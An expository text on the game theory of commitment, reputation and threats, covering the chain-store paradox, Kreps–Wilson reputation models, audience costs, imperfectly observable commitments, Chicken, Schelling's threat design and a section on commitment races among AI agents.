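| The competitor enters and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning backwards from the last town shows why the store shouldn't fight the first few competitors, even though it would like to do so to frighten off the rest.

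1. In town 20, the store has no later competitors to frighten. If the competitor enters, the store gets 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting, so it shares. The competitor can work this out, and enters to get 2 instead of 1.
2. In town 19, the store knows that the last competitor will enter whatever happens now. A price war would cost it 2 and deter nobody, so it shares, and the competitor enters.
3. The same argument applies to town 18, then to town 17, and so on back to town 1. Every competitor enters, the store never fights, and it earns 2 in each town, or 40 in all.

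This is hard to accept as advice. If the store's reputation deterred the first 17 competitors and the store shared the last three markets, it would earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Trockel considers a less favourable case, in which the store has to fight the first seven competitors and earns nothing from them. If the next nine stay out, it has made 45 with four towns left. Selten found deterrence more plausible than the result of his proof. He expected well-informed players to disobey the theory, and looked for the explanation in the limits of human reasoning.

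### How a small doubt restores deterrence

Other theorists kept the players fully rational and changed what they know. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson 1982), the competitors think there is a small chance that the store is stubborn, meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. An ordinary store has the payoffs in the table, but it can imitate a stubborn one. Kreps and Wilson work through a case with a one-in-ten chance of stubbornness, which fits Selten's payoffs after rescaling. A competitor gets 1 by staying out and 2 by entering without a fight, so it enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below one-half.

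| Town | Chance that the store is stubborn | What an ordinary store does if the competitor enters | Overall chance of a fight | What the competitor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 1 in 10 | Always fights | 100% | Stays out |
| 17 | 1 in 10 | Fights 7 times in 9 | 80% | Stays out |
| 18 | 1 in 10 | Fights 1 time in 3 | 40% | Enters |
| 19, after a fight in 18 | 1 in 4 | Fights 1 time in 3 | 50% | Could do either |
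| 20, after fights in 18 and 19 | 1 in 2 | Never fights | 50% | Could do either |

An ordinary store would fight in the early towns, because sharing even once would prove that it wasn't stubborn, and every later competitor would then enter. In town 16, for instance, fighting would cost the store 2 but would keep the competitor out of town 17, a gain of 3. The competitors foresee this and stay out, so the store never has to fight.

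In town 18, an ordinary store has to bluff some of the time by fighting. Suppose there are ten stores, one stubborn and nine ordinary, and the stubborn store and three of the ordinary ones fight. A competitor who sees a fight now thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the store is stubborn. If ordinary stores always fought, a fight would deter nobody, because the next competitor would learn nothing from it. If they never fought, a fight would prove that a store was stubborn, and every ordinary store would want to fight in order to seem stubborn.

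An ordinary store expects to earn 91, the same total as if it deterred 17 competitors and shared with three. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is stubborn keeps competitors out while more than ten towns remain. Such a small chance is enough because a competitor enters only if it sees at least an even chance that the store will give way. If the store fights instead, competitors have seen something that had at most an even chance of happening, so they at least double their estimate that the store is stubborn. Three doublings would raise an estimate of one in ten to eight in ten, which is high enough to keep every competitor out.

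Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming any taste for fighting. In their version, competitors suspect that the store may have no choice but to fight. Economists had often argued that price wars against newcomers were irrational because a firm has cheaper ways to protect a monopoly. Milgrom and Roberts replied that a price war that loses money in one market can still be profitable overall if it deters entry into others.

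Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that even if every competitor knew the store was ordinary, each might be unsure that the others knew it. Each would then expect the store to fight to impress the rest. Selten's proof requires everyone to know the store's payoffs, to know that everyone else knows them, and so on without end. Real competitors rarely know so much about one another, so the paradox is a poor guide to practice.

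The repair works only if the store cares enough about future profit. With these payoffs, a store that values profit in the next town less than two-fifths as much as profit in the present one will share with the first competitor who enters. Kreps and Wilson also had to assume that competitors never take a fight as a sign of weakness. Without that assumption, the game has other equilibria, including some in which even a stubborn store holds back because fighting would encourage the next competitor. The assumption is reasonable for price wars, but it may fail elsewhere, since an observer could think that a government is attacking because it is desperate.

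Trockel wasn't satisfied with explaining the paradox by doubt about the store's payoffs. He proposed that the store might as well choose its response before it knows whether the competitor will enter, as long as it keeps the choice secret. Staying out is then a best reply for a competitor who expects a fight, and the store loses nothing by planning a fight that never happens. Peaceful entry and deterrence are both equilibria of the rewritten game, and the store's record can lead competitors to expect a fight. A reputation therefore resembles one of Schelling's focal points. Trockel conceded that deterrence is implausible in a single town but becomes more plausible as the number of towns grows. His version is less convincing than the others if the store can reconsider after the competitor enters, because it would then still prefer to share the market.

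### When both sides may be stubborn

In Kreps and Wilson's first model, the result is the same whether the store faces 20 competitors or the same one 20 times, which supports Schelling's point about the opponent as audience. The result changes if the store also suspects that its single opponent may be stubborn. Each side then has a reputation to protect, and they may fight a long price war even though both are almost certain at the start to lose money in it. Each keeps fighting, hoping that the other is about to give up.

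Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, applied this idea to dividing a gain. Their model includes bargainers who demand a certain share and never accept less, and ordinary bargainers who can imitate them. According to Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, the results of earlier models had depended heavily on who made the offers and how much time passed between them. In Abreu and Gul's model, these details stop mattering if the players can make offers frequently. The bargaining then becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede.

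In a small example, Row and Column are dividing $100, and each has demanded $60. Each has a one-in-ten chance of being stubborn. An ordinary player can concede at any time and take $40. Delay reduces the value of money to Row by 5 per cent a week and to Column by 10 per cent, so Row is more patient.

1. By waiting a week instead of taking $40 now, Column loses about $4. If Row concedes, Column gains an extra $20. Column is therefore willing to wait only if Row concedes at a rate of about 20 per cent a week.
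2. Waiting costs Row only $2 a week, so Row is willing to wait if Column concedes at about 10 per cent a week.
3. Since an ordinary Row would concede faster, each week that Row holds out is stronger evidence of stubbornness. At these rates, Column would be certain after about 11½ weeks that Row was stubborn, but Row would need 23 weeks to be certain about Column.
4. Once Column is certain, waiting any longer is pointless. For both players to reach certainty at the same time, Column has to concede at the very start with a probability of about 68 per cent.

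Row gets about $54 on average and Column $40. The remaining $6 is lost to delay and to the chance that neither ever gives way. If each side has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stubborn, Column concedes immediately about 97 per cent of the time. If Column is known not to be stubborn but Row might be, Column always concedes immediately.

Abreu and Gul proved the general result that delay disappears as the chance of stubbornness goes to zero. If the players can also choose among many possible demands to imitate, their shares are inversely proportional to their impatience. Here Row would get about $67 and Column $33. A reputation for stubbornness therefore helps the more patient player more, and a bargainer in a hurry gains little from a tough opening demand that a patient opponent can match.

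Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a series of laboratory experiments by introducing bargainers who stuck to their demands. The subjects imitated them, as the theory predicts, and the results agreed qualitatively with the theory. Embrey and colleagues also found signs of an opposite type of player, who concedes in the opening demand. The experiments are good evidence that people will pose as stubborn when they have reason to believe that stubborn bargainers exist. The evidence is weaker for negotiations outside the laboratory, where nobody introduces stubborn bargainers and the parties may disagree about how common they are.

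### Putting a leader's standing at risk

Damage to a leader's reputation with voters can also serve as the penalty. Schelling observed that governments often seem to prepare for negotiations by making public statements meant to arouse "a public opinion that permits no concessions". If a negotiator can arrange for critics to accuse him of appeasement over every small concession, he visibly makes himself unable to concede. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the domestic penalty a leader suffers for making a public threat and backing down.

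An audience cost works like any other penalty. Suppose that a leader would lose 10 by carrying out a threat and 6 by backing down. Without an audience, he would back down. An audience cost of 5 raises the loss from backing down to 11, so he would carry out the threat. An audience cost of 3 raises it only to 9, so he would still back down and would simply lose more.

This assumes that voters object only to inconsistency, but they may also object to the fighting. If they would take 3 from a leader who carried out the threat, he would lose 13 by carrying it out and 11 by backing down, so he would back down after all. Only the difference between the two punishments helps to bind him. Voters who dislike a leader for having threatened anyone don't bind him, because they punish him equally whatever he does next.

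Leaders can also avoid most of the penalty for backing down by keeping their threats vague. One who warns of "serious consequences" can later describe almost any response as keeping his word. That protects him if the threat fails, but it also gives the other government less reason to believe him. Audience costs could therefore be large even if few leaders have suffered for backing down, because those who expected to suffer most may have made only vague threats or none.

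The other government also has to know about the penalty, as the seller had to know about the bet. It may overlook a large penalty if it misjudges the leader's voters or thinks he can control the press.

### Do states have reputations for resolve?

A state's resolve is its willingness to accept losses rather than give way. Myerson argues that a state can rationally accept short-run losses to carry out its threats if failing to deter aggression would do it enough harm in the long run. The reputation that matters is the one it has with the states it wants to deter, since their behaviour would change. They have to understand the policy in detail and be able to judge whether the state has kept to it. If the policy is vague, the state will be tempted to deny that it applies when carrying it out would bring losses.

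Myerson's example comes from Thucydides's history of the Peloponnesian War. Athens dominated the Aegean islands, most of them settled by ethnic Ionians, and demanded that Melos, a Dorian island, submit too. The Melians suggested that Athens could spare them and keep its reputation, because other islands would understand that it ruled only Ionians. The Athenians feared that the others would see an island getting away with defiance, and that many would revolt at once. They destroyed Melos, although this took an expensive expedition.

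Either reading of Athens's policy could have held if everyone had shared it. Athens and Melos disagreed about what other islands would infer, and neither could settle that alone. The story shows leaders acting on a fear for their reputation, but not that the fear was justified, because nobody found out what the islands would have done if Athens had spared Melos.

Scholars of international relations still disagree about how much a state's past behaviour affects how its adversaries treat it. Sceptics think adversaries look mainly at the power and interests at stake in the present crisis. The chain-store models help explain how both sides could be partly right. The store's record is informative because its hidden preference for fighting or sharing is the same in every town. But states face crises over very different stakes, so giving way over something trivial may reveal little about what they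 would do over something vital.

Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state is resolute. If resolute states give way in 30 per cent of crises like the last one, and irresolute states in 90 per cent, a retreat lowers that estimate to 25 per cent. But if the stakes are so low that both kinds of state would give way 90 per cent of the time, a retreat leaves the estimate at 50 per cent. A leader who fights over a trivial issue to protect the country's reputation may therefore gain nothing, unless adversaries already regard that issue as a test.

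Researchers can also reach different answers by measuring different things. A historian might read what officials said during a crisis to see whether they mentioned the opponent's record. But officials may spend a crisis discussing troops and interests because the opponent's reputation is already part of their assumptions, or because it influenced the earlier decision to start the crisis. Another researcher might count later disputes to see whether states that backed down faced more challenges. A rise in challenges, however, might come from a loss of military power that also explains why the state backed down.

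Successful deterrence makes the evidence even harder to interpret. In Kreps and Wilson's example, nobody enters the first 17 towns, so the store fights nobody there. Someone who studied only the towns with new shops would look at the last few, where the reputation is weakening, and would miss nearly all of its effect.

### Questions to ask before relying on a reputation

1. What would giving way cost you in later dealings, and is that more than you would save by giving way now? If the series is about to end, or you care little about the future, the answer is probably no.
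2. Who has to notice, and will they learn both what you demanded and what you accepted?
3. Could you describe a retreat as a success? If you can see how, assume that the other side can too.
4. Does anybody have a reason to think that you might really be stubborn? A small doubt can be enough, but one visible surrender may remove it.
5. Does the other side have a reputation to protect as well? If so, work out which of you can wait longer before you make a demand that neither of you can drop.
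6. If you are relying on voters, would they punish you more for backing down than for carrying out the threat?
7. Will your adversaries see this case as the same kind of case as the ones you hope to influence? Try to find out how they describe your policy, because their description is the one that will guide their next move.

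## Making a commitment visible and avoiding a clash of commitments

A bet, a public pledge or a reputation can hold a bargainer to his position even if the other side has never heard of it. He has then given up choices for nothing, because the other side will keep acting as though he still had them. Schelling called such a commitment "a needless surrender of flexibility".

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, measured the loss in an experiment. Two players, A and B, each demanded part of 100 points, and if the demands came to more than 100, neither got anything. A demanded first. B could look at A's demand before replying, or could irrevocably choose not to look. Looking lets A demand most of the points and leave B to take the rest. If A knows that B won't look, an equal split is the obvious claim for both. In one version the experimenters told A what B had chosen,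 and in another they didn't.

| B's average earnings | B looked | B chose not to look |
|---|---|---|
| A knew B's choice | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| A didn't know | 33.7 | 21.4 |

When A didn't know whether B had looked, A demanded about 60 on average. The B players who hadn't looked demanded 49, so many pairs ended with nothing. Subjects learned slowly that refusing to look worked better when A knew about it. When A knew, fewer than 40 per cent of B players refused in the first round, but more than 85 per cent did by the end of fifteen rounds. When A didn't know, only 18 per cent refused over the whole experiment. B players chose for themselves whether to look, so the gaps in earnings may partly reflect which players chose to look, but the gaps are large and in the direction Schelling predicted.

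Telling the other side about a commitment isn't enough if a bluffer would say the same thing. The house buyer has to show the seller the signed bet, and the seller has to believe that it covers this house and that the buyer can't quietly cancel it. Schelling gives the example of a man who knocks on a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because bloodshot eyes are harder to fake than words.

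In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has committed itself to retaliation by building a machine that will automatically destroy life on earth if anyone attacks the country. Nobody can switch the machine off. But the Soviet leader has put off announcing it, and an American general who doesn't know it exists has already sent his bombers.

The Soviet Union built a system loosely similar to this machine. Perimeter, which entered service in the 1980s, was a backup for the normal chain of command. If a nuclear strike had killed the leadership, Perimeter could have launched special rockets to broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. By most accounts it wasn't fully automatic, because officers in a protected bunker had to make the final decision. The Soviet government kept it secret, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s.

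Perimeter may have had a different purpose from the doomsday machine in the film, so keeping it secret was not necessarily the same mistake. A leader who trusts that retaliation would follow even his own death has less reason to fire at the first doubtful warning. Perimeter could give Soviet leaders that reassurance without anyone in Washington knowing, but it could add to American fears of retaliation only if American planners knew or suspected that it existed.

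### When the other side might misread the move

Many commitments are only partly visible. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that in theory even a small chance of error in observing a commitment can remove its whole advantage. The game below is close to his example and comes from an experiment by Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, with the choices renamed. Two firms share a market. The leader either expands or holds back, and the follower then yields or stands firm. The payoffs (leader, follower) are in German marks.

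| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader holds back** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's move, it yields if the leader expands and stands firm otherwise, so the leader expands and gets 4.80. If the follower doesn't see the move, the leader does better by holding back, whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it stands firm and the leader gets 3.20, which is 1.60 less than when the move is visible.

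Now suppose that the follower gets a report of the leader's move, and that the report is wrong one time in a hundred.

1. Suppose the leader is certain to expand, and the follower knows it.
2. If the report says that the leader held back, the follower should put this down to error and yield anyway.
3. But if the follower yields whatever the report says, the leader can hold back and get 6.40 instead of 4.80.
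4. So the leader can't be certain to expand in any equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning those that leave nothing to chance, is for the leader to hold back and the follower to ignore the report and stand firm. The leader gets 3.20, as if nobody could see the move at all.

Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found a similar effect when the report is accurate but the follower has to pay a little to see it. A follower who is already sure of the leader's move won't pay to check it, and if the follower won't check, the leader has no reason to expand.

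Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed odds. In this game, the leader can expand 99 times in 100. The follower always yields to a report of expansion, and yields 49 per cent of the time to a report of holding back. A report of holding back is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower loses nothing by choosing its reply at random. The leader averages 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. Even with an error rate of one in ten, the corresponding average is 4.60.

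Another mixed equilibrium is close to Bagwell's, and in it the leader hardly ever expands, so one has to explain why players would settle on the mixed equilibrium that favours the leader. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that it is selected by a method for choosing among equilibria based partly on Harsanyi and Selten's. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that, apart from special cases, small errors in observation always leave an equilibrium close to at least one of those found by reasoning backwards under perfect observation. But when Oechssler and Schlag (2001) modelled players who learn or evolve instead of calculating, almost all the processes they studied allowed the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage.

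Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, made a more practical objection. Bagwell's argument depends on a follower so sure of the leader's move that no report could change its mind. Real followers are rarely that sure, because the leader might be irrational, have unusual aims or misjudge the situation. In the game above, the follower's doubt only has to exceed the error rate. If 2 per cent of leaders hold back out of habit and the error rate is 1 per cent, a report of holding back is more likely to be true than false, so the follower acts on it. An ordinary leader then gets 4.77 on average by expanding and 3.23 by holding back, and the advantage returns without any mixing.

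Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also considered a leader who doesn't know whether the follower will see the move. In their example, the leader gets 7 by committing if the follower gives way. If the follower expects the commitment but the leader doesn't make it, the leader gets 10 when the follower doesn't see the move and 6 when it does. Committing is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the follower sees the move is at least three in four. When that chance is two in three or less, the only pure-strategy equilibrium has no commitment, and the leader gets 6.

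Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students in Berlin. In the version without errors, followers read the leader's decision directly. In the versions with errors, each leader wrote a decision on a sticker inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip, which determined whether the report on the outside was true. Followers knew the error rate and made their own decisions before opening the envelope. Nobody played the same opponent twice. Twenty-two more students later played ten rounds with the higher error rate.

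| Error rate | Leaders who expanded, first round | Leaders who expanded, last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 per cent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 per cent | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 per cent, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The first rounds at the higher error rate gave Bagwell's result some support, but leaders expanded more often as they gained experience. In the games with errors, followers who received a report of expansion stood firm in only 16 of 212 cases. They treated the report as true, and the leaders learned to rely on this. In the games without errors, fewer leaders expanded at the end, which Huck and Müller thought was due to boredom.

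The results are strong evidence against the claim that a slight error destroys a commitment in practice. They are weaker evidence for van Damme and Hurkens's exact odds, since few followers received a report that the leader had held back. The leaders also had only two choices, and Huck and Müller suspected that a leader with more choices might keep only part of the advantage.

### Letters that cross in the post

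A visible commitment can still arrive too late. Schelling asked what would happen if two people who are both bound by "cross my heart" had to bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer when he signs it, but the other person doesn't learn of it until it arrives. Both may sign before either reads, and if their offers are incompatible, there is no sale. (Someone known to be out of reach of letters has an advantage, since the other person's commitment can't deter his.)

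Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer and $15,000 to the seller. The buyer can commit to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000. If neither commits, they agree on the midpoint, $17,500. The table shows what each gains, with the buyer's gain listed first.

| | Seller commits | Seller stays free |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer commits** | 0, 0 | $4,000, $1,000 |
| **Buyer stays free** | $1,000, $4,000 | $2,500, $2,500 |

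Each player wants to commit if the other stays free, and to stay free if the other commits. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face.

| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row drives straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Chicken has two pure-strategy equilibria. In each, one driver swerves and the other drives straight. Neither driver has a reason to accept the losing role, and without communication they can't tell which equilibrium they are in. There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let *q* be the chance that Column drives straight.

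1. If Row swerves, he gets −1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, which averages −*q*.
2. If Row drives straight, he gets −10 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 − 11*q*.
3. Row is willing to leave the choice to chance only if these are equal, which makes *q* one in ten. The same holds for Column.
4. Both drive straight, and crash, one time in a hundred. Each driver averages −0.1, which is worse than the 0 each would get if both were sure to swerve.

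If each driver lost 100 instead of 10 in a crash, each would drive straight one time in a hundred, and they would crash once in 10,000 games. The buyer and seller risk much less, since a failed sale only leaves them where they started. In their mixed equilibrium each commits 60 per cent of the time, so the sale fails 36 per cent of the time, and each gains $1,600 on average instead of $2,500. These odds are at best a rough guide, because a player who is indifferent between two choices has no particular reason to mix them in the equilibrium proportion.

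### Throwing away the steering wheel

Row can escape this uncertainty by pulling off his steering wheel and throwing it out of the window while Column watches. Column can now swerve and get −1 or drive straight and get −10, so he swerves, and Row gets 1. If Column is looking the other way, he still drives straight one time in ten, and Row averages −0.1, the same as he expected before he threw the wheel away. Row has also lost the chance to swerve if he sees that Column won't.

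If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, each sees the other's commitment too late to respond, and they crash. So before they choose whether to swerve, the drivers face an earlier game of Chicken over whether to throw away the wheel. Suppose they make that choice simultaneously, and if both keep their wheels they play the original game, with its 1 per cent risk of a crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each throws away the wheel about 11 per cent of the time. Throwing away the wheel helps a driver when only that driver can do it, but when both can, the overall chance of a crash almost doubles, to just under 2 per cent, and so does each driver's average loss.

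### How rational bargainers reach deadlock

The buyer and seller can also end up without a sale when neither has misjudged the other. Commitments sometimes fail to hold, because the directors meet early after all or the holder of the bet agrees to cancel it. Suppose each side's attempt to commit has an even chance of holding, and neither side learns whether an attempt has held until both have made theirs.

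| Buyer's average gain | Seller attempts to commit | Seller doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer attempts to commit** | $1,875 | $3,250 |
| **Buyer doesn't** | $1,750 | $2,500 |

The buyer and the seller each do better by attempting to commit, whatever the other does, so both try. One time in four, both commitments hold and the sale fails. Each side averages $1,875, but would have had $2,500 if neither had tried. The attempt is attractive because commitments can fail, and the seller's may collapse while the buyer's holds. If attempts succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, the buyer would prefer not to try against a seller who was sure to, and the game would be Chicken again.

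Larger demands remove even that restraint. Suppose the buyer commits to a price just above $15,000 and the seller to one just below $20,000. Giving way to such a demand gains almost nothing, so each side loses almost nothing by attempting to commit as well. If both sides attempt it and each attempt holds 90 per cent of the time, the sale fails 81 per cent of the time, and each side averages less than $500. More reliable commitments have made deadlock more likely. A bargainer therefore has another reason to leave the other side something worth having, besides the risk that it will refuse out of anger.

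Deadlock is easier to avoid when commitments are partial, as *Commitment Tactics* initially assumes, because the bargainers can back down if they accept a penalty. The side that would suffer more from backing down can get the larger share, even though it might seem to be the weaker one.

Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and each publicly demands a share. Both know that A loses a further $2 in embarrassment for every dollar she falls short of her demand, and that B loses a further $1 for every dollar short. If their demands add up to more than $100, they agree on the division that maximizes the product of their net gains, a rule John Nash proposed for bargaining problems.

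Demands of $50 each wouldn't be stable. If A raised hers to $60, they would settle on $57.50 for her and $42.50 for B. A would lose $5 for retreating by $2.50, which would leave her with $52.50 instead of $50. Demands of $60 for A and $40 for B are stable. If B raised his to $50, they would again settle on $57.50 and $42.50. B would get $2.50 more in cash but lose $7.50 for retreating, which would leave him with $35 instead of $40.

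In general, if A loses an extra *a* for each dollar of retreat and B loses an extra *b*, A's share of the total is (1 + *a*) / (2 + *a* + *b*). A higher cost of backing down raises a player's share because the player who loses more by conceding makes smaller concessions in the settlement. Neither side pays this cost, since their demands are compatible from the start. But this depends on both sides knowing *a* and *b*. A bargainer who underestimates the other's cost may demand too much, and both will then have to retreat.

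### Commitment races

If an early commitment is worth more than a late one, each side has a reason to commit first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) applied this reasoning to AI systems. His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care whether its present options are bad because somebody behaved maliciously in the past. If it learns that another agent has already committed to a greedy demand, it gives way as long as that is better than fighting.

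This makes it profitable to commit first against a consequentialist, and risky for the consequentialist to learn of the other side's commitment. A buyer who reads the seller's letter before signing may find a commitment in it, and he will then accept a price of $19,000. If he signs before reading, the seller may have to accept $16,000. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it knows what the other has done, and possibly before it has thought about what it should demand. If both do this, they may bind themselves to incompatible demands that either would have avoided with a little more thought.

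Kokotajlo thought the pressure would be even greater in acausal bargaining, where agents respond to predictions of one another's reasoning without having to communicate. An agent whose thoughts the others can read can't bluff, so it has to actually commit, and quickly.

An agent gains from winning the race only if the others give way. Kokotajlo describes a board game in which a friend announced that he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo played a certain move. Kokotajlo played it anyway. If an agent is known to refuse such demands, even at a loss, others have less reason to make them. In the house example, a buyer who commits to $16,000 gains $4,000 if the seller accepts, compared with $2,500 without a commitment. If more than three in eight sellers would refuse on principle, the buyer does better on average without the commitment. But an agent that refuses exploitative demands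 needs a standard for telling them from fair ones. If the buyer and seller have different standards, each may see the other as the exploiter, and they are deadlocked again.

Another proposed remedy is a compulsory delay. Each agent announces its commitment, but the commitment doesn't bind until a fixed period has passed, when the agent can confirm or withdraw it after seeing what the others have announced. If the buyer and seller agree that incompatible commitments will both lapse, they fall back on $17,500, and letters that cross in the post do no harm. Agents may then race to confirm first, so the rules have to cover confirmation too. The delay also fails if either side can bind itself in some other way before the period begins.

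Some writers on AI have suggested that agents should be "updateless", which means choosing a policy as if they had not yet learned anything about their situation, and then keeping to it. An updateless agent wouldn't fear learning about the other side's commitment, because the news couldn't make it abandon the best policy. But adopting such a policy is like making many commitments at once, based on whatever the agent believed at the start. In a world with many other agents, those beliefs are likely to leave out something important.

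Sceptics may be right that an AI system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to stay out of the race, but the bargainers in the deadlock example reasoned correctly and still lost as a result. A stronger objection is that a very early commitment is hard to make effective. The agent has to choose a demand while it knows little about what the other side can concede, and later has to prove that it is bound. If it can't prove this, it has given up its flexibility for nothing.

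People don't always commit early, even when they would benefit from it. Poulsen and Roos discuss an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann in which two firms could set their output early or late. Moving early was the better choice whatever the other firm did, yet many subjects waited. Fonseca and his colleagues suggested that some may have disliked unequal results or wanted to see what the other firm would do. An AI system trained on human behaviour might also wait, but an agent that fitted Kokotajlo's definition would do so only if it expected to gain by it.

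## Designing a deterrent threat

Schelling described a threat as a commitment that if the other side acts in a certain way, one will do something that one would by then obviously prefer not to do. It differs from the commitment of a house buyer who binds himself to pay no more than $16,000, because the buyer has fixed his own action whatever the seller does.

Schelling distinguished threats from warnings. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would presumably rather not kill someone over a trespass. A shop that says it will match any competitor's price cut may also be giving a warning, if it would match the cut anyway. A person may have trouble proving that a warning is true, but before he can prove a threat he has to make it true, with a penalty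 or one of the other devices described earlier.

A threat is a response, so it can work only if the other side moves first. A threatener who has to move first can sometimes overcome this by demanding a promise about what the other side will do later. Schelling's example is a robber whose rich victim has no money on him. The robber has to take a hostage until the money arrives, and also needs a believable way to promise to return the hostage without getting caught.

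### Why a threat can hurt its maker more than its target

The game below follows the pattern of one of Schelling's, with illustrative payoffs (Row, Column). Column moves first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Row's best reply to either move is Top, so Column plays Left and gets 2. Row can't improve on this with an unconditional commitment. If he binds himself to Top, Column still plays Left, and if he binds himself to Bottom, both get nothing. He has to commit to playing Bottom if Column plays Left, while staying free to play Top if Column plays Right. If Column believes him, Left is worth 0 to Column and Right is worth 1, so Column plays Right and Row gets 2.

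Now suppose Row would get −10 instead of 0 at Bottom–Left. Carrying out the threat would lower Row's payoff by 11 and Column's by only 2, compared with Top–Left. Column still has to choose between 0 and 1, so the threat works just as well as before, provided Column believes it.

This contradicted the leading textbook of the time, in which Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a plausible threat as one whose maker could say, "This will hurt you more than it hurts me." Schelling replied that nobody could understand price wars, lawsuits or extortion on that basis. One of his examples came from a history of India. The Bhats and Charans, bards of the country's west, carried treasure through areas where even a strong escort couldn't have protected it. If robbers approached, a bard would threaten to gash his own limbs and then stab himself in the heart. Most robbers were too afraid of causing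 a bard's death to continue.

The threatener's loss from carrying out the threat also affects how large a penalty he needs and how much risk of failure he can accept. Row can make his threat believable with any penalty above 1 in the first version of the game, but he needs one above 11 in the second. Column might also ignore the threat by mistake. Row gains 1 if the threat works, and if it fails he loses 1 in the first version and 11 in the second. The threat is therefore worth making only if the chance of failure is below one in two in the first version and one in twelve in the second. Schelling accepted that Luce and Raiffa's criterion contains some truth once players can make mistakes.

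Schelling thought that the harm threatened against the target could be too large only if its size made people doubt the threat. A long prison sentence for overstaying at a parking meter would be excessive, but it would do no harm if every driver believed in it and obeyed. This conclusion also assumes that nobody makes a mistake.

### Threats that fail without a promise

In another of Schelling's games, Row can't succeed with a threat alone. Column again moves first.

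| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

1. Without any commitment, Row would answer Left with Top and Right with Bottom. Column gets 5 from Left and 0 from Right, so Column plays Left and Row gets 2.
2. Suppose Row only threatens to answer Left with Bottom. Column now gets 1 from Left, but still gets 0 from Right, because Row would take his 5. Column plays Left anyway, and Row ends up with 1.
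3. Suppose Row only promises to answer Right with Top. Column would get 4 from Right but 5 from Left, so Column plays Left and Row gets 2.
4. If Row makes both the threat and the promise, Column gets 1 from Left and 4 from Right. Column plays Right, and both players get 4.

In one sentence of the book, Schelling put Row's gain at "5 rather than 2", but it is 4 in his table. Row gives up the extra 1 to keep his promise.

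Once Row has made the threat, Column is better off with the promise, but Column would be better off still without either. If Column can visibly reject the promise in advance, Row knows that his threat would fail, so he has no reason to make it and Column keeps the 5.

Schelling pointed out that a government can't make spies come forward just by threatening to hunt them relentlessly. It also has to promise them immunity. In another of his examples, a man with six bullets holds up twenty others. They could overpower him if they were willing to lose six people. They could disarm him without losing anyone if they could commit themselves to attacking him if he resisted and sparing his life if he surrendered. But they would need to agree on the plan, and he would have to understand their language. If he can stop them from talking to each other by threatening to shoot any two who do, he may prevent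 them from making their threat.

A threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if it comes with an assurance, usually unspoken, that the destruction won't follow if the enemy complies. If the enemy expects an attack whatever it does, it may decide to strike first.

### Choosing what to forbid and how to respond

A threat is less believable if it is vague or has a visible loophole, because once someone has done the forbidden act, both sides would rather decide that it didn't quite count. Schelling therefore advised leaving as little room for judgement as possible and tying the threat to something everyone can observe.

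The observable act may be harmless in itself. A law may have to punish carrying weapons because nobody could reliably catch people using them, or punish being near a crime because nobody could prove who committed it. These rules are somewhat arbitrary and will sometimes catch people who meant no harm. A threatener has to weigh these drawbacks against the uncertainty of a rule about intentions.

A large threat is often easier to believe if the threatener divides it into small ones, as the donor in an earlier section does by cutting aid a little for each misuse of funds. This works only if both the offence and the punishment can be divided. If the offence is a single act, the threatener may be able to punish the preparations instead. Schelling suggested that a man who wants to kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it.

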